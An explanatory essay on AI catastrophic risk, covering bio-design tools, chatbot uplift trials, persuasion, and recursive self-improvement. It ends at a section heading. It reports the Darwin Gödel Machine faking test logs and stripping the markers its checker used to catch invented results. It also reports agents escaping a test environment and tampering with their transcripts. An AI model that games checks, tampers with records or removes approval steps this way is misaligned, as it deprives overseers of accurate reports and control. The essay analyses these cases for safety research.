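Suppose an AI agent runs a freight company and could easily sabotage another firm's bookings. If the two firms compete for space at a port, sabotage might help the agent's company. If the agent's company depends on the other firm's lorries, sabotage would leave its own cargo on the dock. If one firm carries goods by sea and the other by land, each may gain when the other does well. The agent has the same skills in all three cases but has a motive for harm mainly in the first.

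Power-intelligence also works better than breadth as a measure of danger in the hacking example. Suppose a model can break into 60% of companies, but only 5% after a year of repairs. The model is just as general but has lost most of its influence, and a measure of danger should reflect that loss.

Power-intelligence is mainly useful for thinking about loss of control and conflict between agents, and is a poor guide to misuse and accidents. A chatbot that helps a poisoner has no incentive to hurt anyone, so it would not count as dangerous under this definition unless one treated the poisoner and the chatbot as a single agent. The shared model that fails at the hospitals on the same day would not count either, because nobody gains from the harm.

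Power-intelligence is also hard to measure in advance. A developer can test a model's range of skills before release, but its influence will depend on what rivals, customers and defenders do later. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* notes that the kinds of skill that bring power can shift dramatically as society and technology change. The measure also depends on which environments count as similar. A high score across a narrow class of environments is little help in predicting how an agent will do in new situations. If the class is wide enough to include markets, elections and computer networks, an agent will need many different skills to score well, and power-intelligence starts to resemble generality.

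*Trust and Cooperation* argues that the threat comes from "super-power" more than superintelligence, since people could put a system of less than human intelligence in control of something that could destroy them. On this view, the danger depends almost entirely on the access and control people give a model, rather than on the model itself. This is a good objection to the idea that only brilliant machines are dangerous, but it leaves out systems that gain power nobody meant to give them. A wide range of skills would help a system most in those cases.

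A more practical alternative is to test for particular abilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry", so there is no clear answer to whether such a system is "general". A system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes. The paper recommends that governments watch for specific capabilities, such as expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Testers can look for these without agreeing on what AGI means, and even a narrow biological tool might have some of the virology capability.

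## Can a narrow or passive AI system cause a catastrophe?

An AI system with no goals of its own could still be dangerous in the way a nuclear missile is, because people could use it to do harm. Someone who wants to kill thousands of people may lack only a skill, such as designing a virus, and a system could supply that skill without having goals or acting on its own. Even Scientist AI would not remove this danger, because its users would still have their own goals.

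On this argument, the worst a system can do depends mainly on the field it is competent in. A superhuman designer of viruses might be useful to a terrorist in a way that a superhuman chess program is not. Toh and Jain's access scheme applies the idea by placing systems specialised for biological design, defence or critical infrastructure in a stricter tier than equally capable general-purpose systems. This is a good reason to pay attention to the field, but it doesn't make narrowness itself dangerous. A general-purpose model that designed viruses equally well would have the same worst case, and it could also help with the other steps of an attack. A narrow tool is more dangerous only if it is better at the harmful task or easier for people who would misuse it to get.

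### Tools that design molecules and genomes

Biologists use many AI systems that take in data about a molecule or gene and return a prediction or design, without chatting or taking actions. Grey and Segerie distinguish these systems from chatbots by how they might help an attacker. A chatbot mostly passes on existing knowledge to someone who lacks it, while a design tool might produce something no expert had thought of.

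The best-known warning came in 2022, when Urbina and colleagues used an AI program for discovering medicines to design poisons instead. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules, so they didn't learn how many would have worked. But the experiment showed that designing a tool for a peaceful purpose does little to prevent its misuse.

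In September 2025, a team led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI models had designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. *Science* published the study in August 2026. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the team built 285 of the designs and 16 worked. Some killed bacteria better than the natural virus did.

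About 6% of the designs therefore succeeded, which is plenty for a laboratory that can test 285. Someone who could test only three, at the same success rate, would have about a 16% chance of finding one that worked, so laboratory skill still matters a great deal.

The study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus, as Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out, and no one knows how soon it might. Berke, an expert who spoke to Scientific American, could not say whether the first signs of an ability to design viruses would lead to the full ability within months. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, lists persistent obstacles, including poor data, the complexity of biology and the inability of models to extrapolate beyond their training data. This inability to extrapolate should limit how far a tool can depart from what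 nature has already produced.

### Who can use them?

The research organisation RAND helped assess 57 leading biological AI tools for possible misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 were rated red, meaning high concern, and another 15 amber. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites what appears to be the same assessment and adds that 61.5% of the high-concern tools were fully open source, which would be eight of the 13. It also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

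Someone who can download a biological tool may not be able to use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that many advanced tools require expertise in both biology and computing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) grades risk by combining capability, accessibility and consequences. It rates protein-design tools as a moderate risk in general but a leading concern when the user can also get DNA made. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) cites some researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk, and others who think AI tools are highly likely to help people make weapons.

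A general-purpose agent could supply some of the missing expertise. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such agents and found that they could manage the first steps of choosing and operating biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents might also ignore or disable safeguards inside a tool. Much of the danger would then come from the agent, even though the tool made the design.

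### What a chatbot adds for a beginner

Chatbots do very well on written biology tests. According to a post for METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to a chatbot made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tests.

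Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this help carries over to a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for parts of making a virus. The chatbots ran without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

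Four people with chatbots and five without them completed the core sequence of three tasks. The planners had expected many more successes, as had the experts and experienced forecasters who made predictions.

| | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual completion of the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |

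A difference of one person is almost no evidence of whether chatbots help. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with success this rare, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, which suggested that chatbots multiply a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

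People with chatbots did get further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because manual work is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with the newer ones. The trial may have made the work too easy, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But each participant worked alone after only four hours of training with chatbots, and a determined group might learn to use them better.

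### Help for people who already have the skills

A state weapons programme or a trained biologist has less to learn from a chatbot than a beginner does, but is much closer to being able to use its answers. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, 33 biologists with doctorates answered questions about virology and planned for imaginary catastrophes. Those with access to AI models scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though no plan was fully workable.

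Anthropic has two thresholds for this kind of help, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model would give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons, so it added stricter safeguards as a precaution. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

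These findings fit the pattern in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which describes a large gain in information, a substantial gain in design and a low, uncertain gain in carrying out a whole attack. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how it judges its own models, and outsiders can't easily repeat the tests. But the findings are a serious objection to the view that chatbots are safe because they take no actions, since a well-resourced group can take the actions itself.

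### Narrow systems that act

Some narrow systems can cause harm without further human help because people have already put them in control of something. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. Grey and Segerie note that some shares briefly sold for one cent.

US regulators later traced the "flash crash" partly to a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for an investment fund. Each minute, the program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the first program sell faster.

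A simplified example shows how the program's own sales can make it sell faster without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the market normally trades 10,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, and every contract it sells changes hands ten times. The program first sells 900 contracts, which adds 9,000 trades and brings the total to 19,000. It then sells 1,710, and a minute later 2,439.

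The exchange stopped the fall in prices by pausing futures trading for five seconds. The crash killed nobody, and it is a poor guide to how many people a narrow system could kill. But it shows that several simple programs can cause a failure that none of them would cause alone, and that the failure can develop faster than the people in charge can react. Grey and Segerie worry about the same kind of feedback between automated weapons, where no exchange could pause the fighting and the losses would be permanent.

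AI already helps choose targets in war. Grey and Segerie cite reports to the UN Security Council that autonomous drones tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya. They also describe Lavender, an Israeli system that scores how likely people are to belong to an armed group, with officers setting the score above which someone becomes a target. Lavender is passive, since it only produces a number. But people under battlefield stress may have only seconds to check a suggestion and tend to trust the machine, so their approval may add little protection.

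A nuclear warning system is the clearest case of a narrow, passive system whose errors could kill hundreds of millions. Its only task is to report whether missiles are coming. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported a small American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm.

Better AI might make such errors rarer, but it would not make an alarm trustworthy. Suppose a system checks its sensors once a minute and raises a false alarm once in every 10 million checks, or about once every 19 years. If real attacks came once in 1,000 years and the system caught every one, about 98% of its alarms would still be false. A country that launched automatically on these alarms would be far more likely to start a war than to answer an attack. But most of that danger comes from the missiles and the launch policy, and an ordinary computer fault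 like the one in 1980 could cause the same disaster.

### Talking people into things

A chatbot can also affect the world by changing what people believe. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

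Someone who gives a few pounds to a charity after a pleasant conversation might be much harder to talk into a coup, and the study can't show whether the same advantage would hold there. The number of conversations may matter more than skill in any one of them. A canvasser who persuades 1 person in 100 and has 50 conversations a day would persuade one person every two days. A chatbot that persuades 3 in 100 and has a million conversations a day would persuade 30,000 people daily. That is 60,000 times as many people, and only a factor of three comes from being more persuasive.

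A government or party could choose the cause for such a system to promote, and the chatbot would only have to answer the people who wrote to it. It would be less powerful if opponents used equally good chatbots, or if people became more suspicious of chatbots. Neither would help much in a country where one group controlled all the chatbots that people could use.

### Slow harm from many ordinary systems

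*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that a catastrophe might also come from thousands of AI systems that each do a useful job. Governments and companies have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of that work, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them. This could happen even if tax systems, hiring programs and military drones all worked as their owners intended.

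Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a single decisive disaster with an accumulation of smaller ones, such as cyberattacks, manipulation and economic disruption, each of which weakens society's ability to withstand the next. For example, a country that needs five years to recover from a crisis can survive one every ten years. If one comes every three years, the country never fully recovers, and eventually it will not survive a crisis that it could once have withstood.

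These accounts explain how harm could build up without a rogue agent, but neither includes a good estimate of how likely it is. Slow change leaves time for voters, courts and unions to respond, but people could lose their power to respond as part of that change, and a company or country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. Generality would also speed up the process, because one general-purpose model can be used in many jobs at once. The argument therefore gives more reason to think that narrow systems could cause a catastrophe than that they are the most dangerous kind.

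### Can people police misuse?

One reply to the misuse argument is that few people want to kill millions, and police can catch those who do, whereas a rogue agent would adapt to whatever its opponents did.

The first part depends on how scarce the necessary skills are. Grey and Segerie cite an estimate that about 30,000 people in 2022 could follow even basic instructions for assembling a virus. If 1 person in 100,000 would use this skill for mass murder, we would expect 0.3 such people among the 30,000. If AI gave the skill to 30 million people, we would expect 300, even though the number of people willing to kill had not changed. The trial of beginners suggests that chatbots had not spread the skill in this way by mid-2025.

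Police have an advantage against people who want to build a weapon, because those people have to obtain materials. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report that proposes nine measures, including controls on access to dangerous information and materials. RAND also treats good public health as a deterrent. A group has less reason to start an outbreak if it expects doctors to contain it.

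Governments have not done most of this yet. The Belfer Center notes that safeguards on leading models are mostly voluntary and that the rules for screening DNA orders do not bind the whole private market. In a 2023 test by researchers at MIT, nearly all suppliers filled orders that screening should have caught. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University responded to the bacteriophage study by calling for screening to be required by law. Published models are another weak point, because a developer can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded.

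The second part of the reply is right that a capable rogue agent would be an unusually difficult opponent. It could copy itself, work day and night and change its plans in seconds, and the threat of prison would not deter it. But criminals adapt too, and they can ask a chatbot for advice. Police are also little help when the person misusing AI runs the government, so policing is a much greater advantage against individuals and small groups than against states.

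### When would a narrow tool be worse than a general agent?

A general agent that can operate a narrow tool has all of that tool's dangers as well as its own. The tool can therefore come out ahead only if something keeps the agent from using it, or if the comparison is between systems as people actually run them. For a biological tool to rank above a general agent, all of the following would have to be true:

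- The tool gives its users a dangerous ability that they couldn't get from a general-purpose model or a hired expert.
- Some people who want to cause mass harm can get the tool and carry out the remaining steps.
- Screening, vaccines and other defences would not stop most of their attempts.
- The agent's owners control it well enough to make misuse and loss of control less likely.

The best argument for ranking a tool as most dangerous is that several high-concern tools are open to anyone, while companies keep their strongest agents behind filters. However, experts still have to do much of the work, and agents are making that work easier, which is the best argument against ranking a tool first. Aguirre considers the combination of properties most dangerous but makes an exception for virology.

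Even if all four conditions held, which system is more dangerous would depend on the numbers. If ten groups attempt a biological attack over the next decade, a tool raises each group's chance of success by 1 percentage point, and a successful attack kills 10 million people, the tool adds 1 million expected deaths. If a general agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people over the same decade, it adds 800,000 expected deaths. The tool is slightly worse on these figures, but the agent would be worse if the tool raised each group's chance of success by only half a percentage point. Nobody can estimate any of these chances that precisely.

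## Why would self-improvement make an AI system more dangerous?

A self-improving system can become more capable without waiting for people to improve it, whereas a program that designs proteins, for example, keeps the same abilities until somebody changes it. Self-improvement might also make capabilities rise faster and leave people with a poorer understanding of the system, because they would know less about how each new version came about.

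### Three forms of self-improvement

A system can rewrite its scaffold, update its own weights, or help to train its successor.

Suppose an agent that handles customer complaints can edit its own instructions and tools. It closes more complaints when it skips the step where a manager approves refunds, so it deletes that step. Its weights don't change. Many safeguards, including approval steps, activity logs and spending limits, are part of the scaffold around the model, so an agent that can edit the scaffold may be able to remove them. Such edits probably bring only limited gains in capability, though. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that an agent might redesign its scaffold in seconds, but expects the improvements to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same.

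The agent could instead train itself on records of the complaints it has closed. This is harder for an engineer to check than a new written instruction, because reading the changed weights doesn't show what they do. Training on a narrow set of examples can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated fields, as it did in the experiments with insecure code and risky financial advice.

Helping to train a successor is slower, since a large training run can take months, but it can change far more. An AI system might write the training code, produce the examples, choose the experiments and grade the results. Ord counts this help as recursive self-improvement even if people do most of the work. People can still compare the new model with the old one before using it.

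### From Good's machine to seed AI

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so it could design a better machine than itself. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, quantified a similar idea in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over improving them. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. If this pattern continued, the speed would become infinite four years from the start.

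In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about "seed AI", a system designed to understand and improve its own workings. A seed AI could start out much less capable than the machine in Good's argument, which was already better than people, as long as it was good enough at improving itself for each change to help it find the next.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-rewriting program called the Gödel Machine. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the program would change its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for a large AI system, so the more recent Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test scores instead. A change can raise a test score and still make the system worse at something the test doesn't measure.

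### When does improvement speed up?

Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on whether each gain makes the next one come sooner. A simple model of this is:

dA/dt = k·A^(1+d)

Here A is how good the AI software is, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and k sets the initial pace. d determines how the pace changes as A rises. Each doubling of A takes 2^(−d) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

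| | d = 0.5 | d = 0 | d = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth | 16 days | 12 months | 23 years |
| Total for ten doublings | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better. When d is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and even an endless series of them would take about 41 months in total. When d is −0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, so AI keeps improving but more and more slowly.

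If AI does all the research and doubling A doubles the effective number of AI researchers, then d equals λ − β. Here λ is how strongly the extra researchers speed up progress, and β is how strongly progress slows as the easy ideas get used up. Economists often report the ratio λ/β instead, which they call the returns to research. When the returns are above 1, d is positive and progress accelerates.

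If AI did none of the research, λ would drop out and progress would slow unless companies kept hiring. Consistent with this, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that past estimates for AI software do not meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration without additional feedback loops.

### Why the software would not become infinitely good

In the d = 0.5 example, all the doublings after the tenth would have to fit into about five and a half weeks, which is less time than a single large training run takes today. The equation allows this because it treats every improvement as immediately usable for making the next one.

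Ord corrects this by accounting for the "generation time", the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once. He proves that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If each new version takes at least a week, only 52 versions can appear in a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

Ord thinks AI is more likely to speed up research until the generation time can't get any shorter. Progress would then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off because of limits in the hardware, the training data or the type of algorithm. The plateau might be far above human ability, or the process might stall early.

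This is only mildly reassuring because, as Ord points out, AI research at ten times its present speed would produce a decade's progress every year, even if it never accelerated again.

### Estimates of the returns to research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) argues that AI could cause an intelligence explosion, compressing years of progress into months or less. The 22 researchers who wrote it include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper focuses on software because a company can put better software to work almost immediately, while new chips take years to design and manufacture.

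Their calculation uses estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which measures research effort by the number of published papers. Averaged over three areas of AI, the estimates give a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so d is 0.39 and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and nothing else gets in the way, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months.

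A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Ord's version of the model, like most others, assumes that progress at most doubles, because researchers duplicate one another's work. But the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on λ being this high. If λ is 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, progress still becomes ten times faster in about 23 months.

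Other estimates vary widely. In 2025, the research organisation Forethought published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, and another analysis by Davidson and Houlden. The economist Karthik Tadepalli compares their figures with his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The ranges below were not all calculated the same way.

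| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The measurements are also poor. Ho and Whitfill note that counting papers on language models misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as computer vision. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly over the period studied, so some gains credited to researchers may have come from that growth instead. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, so the true returns could be higher.

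Tadepalli argues that using a single number obscures two separate requirements. AI has to need less computing power, so that the same computers can run more AI researchers, and it has to learn more kinds of research task. If it only becomes more efficient, the work left to people becomes a bottleneck. For example, if people must do a tenth of a project and the rest takes no time, the project is only ten times faster. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same number of AI researchers has to cover more work.

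His central estimates pass both tests, which require values above 1, with 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both values exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run. None of the draws in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

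### Will computers run short?

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power needed to run AI researchers. Researchers also need computers for experiments, and a million AI researchers waiting to use the same machines might achieve little more than a thousand would.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing. In one standard economic formula, this means that adding researchers without adding computers has only a third of the usual effect, which reduces all their estimates of the returns to below 1. Applying this assumption about experiments to the averages that Chan and colleagues used changes d from 0.39 to about −0.54, which turns an explosion into a slowdown close to the slowest column in the first table.

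Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. The available data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, but it might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. The data don't show which assumption is right.

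Even with a firm limit, software progress could accelerate a great deal. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, one version of the economists' formula implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. At that rate, ten years' progress would take four months.

Companies could also buy more computers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by letting economic growth pay for further research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years. The real economy may behave differently from the model, and automating 5% of other research may be harder than it sounds.

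Data could be a bottleneck too. Chan and colleagues note that an AI system can quickly check its own work in mathematics and programming, but that biology may require slow, expensive experiments. An intelligence explosion might therefore make AI excellent at programming long before it is excellent at biology. *State of play of AI progress*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, is more sceptical and predicts that AI will become much more reliable at many tasks without transforming any one field.

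### Tests that go out of date

A safety test gives direct evidence only about the version tested. At the tenth doubling in the d = 0.5 example, a three-week test would finish after the system's software had become twice as good. An agent that edits its scaffold could differ from the tested version by the next morning.

Versions of the same model can perform differently, as the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview did in AISI's simulated attacks. Anyone relying on the first result would have underestimated the second version, though nobody has suggested that the model improved itself between the tests.

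Developers could run automatic tests after every change, as software companies already do. This would catch many known faults, but people would still need time to think of new tests, especially if the system had gained an ability they didn't expect. Developers could also forbid further changes until testing is complete, though this would sacrifice some of the speed that made self-improvement attractive.

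Companies usually use a new model internally before they release it, so a test just before release may come too late. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent testing before internal use. Ord warns that if each release is far more capable than the last, society has no chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability.

### Goals that drift and faults that spread

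Self-improvement could also change what a system is trying to do. The blog post *When AI Builds Itself: Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift* (2026) presents this as more interesting than the speed of improvement, because each version can pass errors on to the next. An agent that handles complaints might train a successor to value closing complaints slightly more and satisfying customers slightly less. Each change could be too small to notice, but the twentieth version could still behave very differently from the first.

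Suppose each new version has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious fault, and every later version inherits it. After 20 versions, the system has about a 33% chance of being faulty. If testers have a 50% chance of finding and removing an existing fault in each version, the figure settles at about 4%. This drift is therefore much less worrying when people keep checking against a fixed standard, though it is more worrying if the faulty system helps to write the tests.

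The argument for instrumental convergence seems to imply that goals would not drift, since an agent that cares about its goal would want its successor to share it. But the agent would face the same problem people face when they train AI: how to reliably give a system the intended goal. It might therefore decide not to build a successor. If it did find a reliable method, the successor would inherit its goal even if that goal was bad.

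AI models can pass traits to other models without anyone intending it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also developed a stronger preference for owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model, but generally not when their base models differed. A developer who used an AI system to produce training data for its successor might therefore pass on a fault that nobody could find by reading the data.

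Ord also worries, as do Chan and colleagues, that a misaligned system could deliberately sabotage the models that come after it by choosing misleading training examples or hiding evidence of a problem. Chan and colleagues don't report any case of this. Their main example of lost oversight is the Hugging Face break-in, which involved escaping a test environment rather than building a successor.

### More work than people can check

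Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that might take a person a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers.

If 4,000 people had to check all that work in an eight-hour day, each would have less than six seconds for every day's worth of human research. This assumes that the AI systems are as good as expert researchers, cost no more to run than current models, and use all of OpenAI's capacity. The estimate of the amount of work could be ten times too high or too low, but even if it is ten times too high, each person would have only about a minute for every day's worth of research.

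People could check a sample of the research, or use other AI systems to check the rest. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. They note that during the Hugging Face break-in, the agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which human checkers would rely on. People may also lose the skill to find faults once they stop doing the research themselves.

The same AI workforce could do safety research, which might help people keep up. In computer security, attackers and defenders could both speed up. The balance is less favourable to defenders in biology, because a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

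### A small lead could become a large one

If progress accelerates, a company that is slightly ahead can pull much further ahead. Suppose two companies follow the d = 0.5 path, with one always three months behind the other. Three months after the leader starts, its software is about 16% better than the other company's. After 39 months, it is more than six times as good. If both companies' software doubled every year instead, the leader's software would stay about 19% better.

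Chan and colleagues fear that a company or government could use such a lead to escape the courts, rivals and institutions that normally limit its power. A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive military advantage might attack first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also lists concentration of power and the lock-in of one group's values among the main challenges. None of this requires a misaligned AI system, since an obedient one could give its owner the same advantage.

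The lead might not last, because competitors can copy ideas, hire staff or steal models. A better model also does not automatically bring political power. Chan and colleagues want governments to monitor how much AI research is automated, develop ways to slow or stop it, and prepare for the consequences. They acknowledge that governments could abuse powers to slow AI, for example by restricting every company except a favoured one.

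### Does an AI system need to improve itself?

Drexler argues that once AI services can do AI research, an agent that rewrites itself would offer little that those services could not. People could use the services to build a new system and replace the old one, much as they update other software. A strongly self-modifying agent is also harder to predict and control.

This is a good argument against letting an agent edit its own safeguards. The company can improve the complaints agent without letting it delete the manager's approval step. Separate services also give people places to inspect the work, although they will only do so if they are willing to wait.

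The argument is much less reassuring about the dangers of speed, because Drexler accepts that automated research services could produce rapid, recursive improvement without a self-modifying agent. The feedback equation is the same in either case, because d depends on how much the new AI helps with research, not on whether it edits its own files. The services could also pass faults to later models or give one company a growing lead.

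## How far do AI systems improve themselves today?

Some AI agents can already rewrite the software around their own models. The best-known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program and tests the result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files. They then repeated this loop 80 times:

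1. A fixed program picks an agent from an archive of working versions. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding test and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent takes the coding test, and joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

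The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The new features were ordinary engineering, such as letting the agent replace a few words in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, or having it attempt a problem several times and choose the best answer. They also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that had played no part in the search. With that model, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

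When the best of many versions is chosen by its score, that score overstates its ability because it includes some luck. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot problems used in the search, but 30.7% on the full set. The gain was therefore about a third smaller than it first appeared, though still large.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes and never updated itself. That version improved at first and then levelled off. Getting better at coding therefore seems to have made the full system better at improving itself, which is a small, real case of the recursive loop. But after about two weeks of computing, the system's best agent on SWE-bench only matched the best open-source agent designed by people. The language model inside it never changed, and people had set both the test and the rules for picking parent agents.

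### An agent that cheated on its own test

The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote a fake log of software tests that it had never run. The agent later read the log and took it as proof that its code worked, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the system.

The researchers set up a separate run to stop the agent from inventing tool results. Their software attached a marker to each real use of a tool, so a marker in the model's own text showed that the model had copied the format and invented the result. One version of the agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without tampering with this check. Another scored 2 after only two changes because it had removed the markers, which its instructions forbade. It went on inventing results, but the checker could no longer detect them.

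The agent may not have intended to cheat. It couldn't see the checking code, and a comment in its edit describes the change as a switch to a more structured format. The search could produce cheating without any intent, because it selected whichever version scored highest and the cheat outscored the honest repair. Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more common when the agent could read the checker. They caught this case by reading the recorded changes, which is easy for two edits and would be much harder for 2,000.

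Later systems remove some of the original limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants as well as its own score, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools during a task. A safety test run before Live-SWE-Agent starts work would therefore cover only its initial version. Hyperagents, a 2026 design, can also edit the procedure that produces their edits, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that they brought gains in more than one field. All these gains depend on the underlying model, and retraining a large model costs far more than rewriting the software around it. Zhang and colleagues left retraining for future work.

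### Does self-improvement make agents less safe?

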